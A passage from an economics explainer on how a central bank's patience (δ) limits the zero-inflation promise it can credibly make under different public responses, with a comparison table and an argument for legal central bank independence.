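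The remaining gap depends on how the public responds. If the public never trusts the bank again, the later losses add up to (1 − k²)δ/(1 − δ), and the same steps give k ≥ 1 − 2δ, so the bank can sustain zero inflation once δ reaches 0.5. If the public instead expects last period's inflation to continue, like the copying predictor, each bit of inflation today also raises next period's expectations. The bank then chooses x to minimise x² − 2x + 2δx, which gives x = 1 − δ.

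| δ | Distrust lasts one period | Distrust lasts forever | Public expects last period's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 0% | 10% |

The threat of permanent distrust is best for the bank in theory, where the public never has to carry it out, but in practice an oil shock could raise inflation and permanently ruin the bank's reputation even though it had kept its promise. The public also has no particular reason to settle on the expectations that would help the bank most.

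A government's δ can be low, as in the first row of the table, exactly when the temptation to inflate is greatest. A government that controls the money supply and expects to lose the next election may care little about what people will expect of its successor. With a δ of 0.25 and a public that forgives after one period, it can't credibly promise inflation below 60 percent of what it would produce without commitment. A law that takes the decision away from it would help far more than another year of good behaviour.
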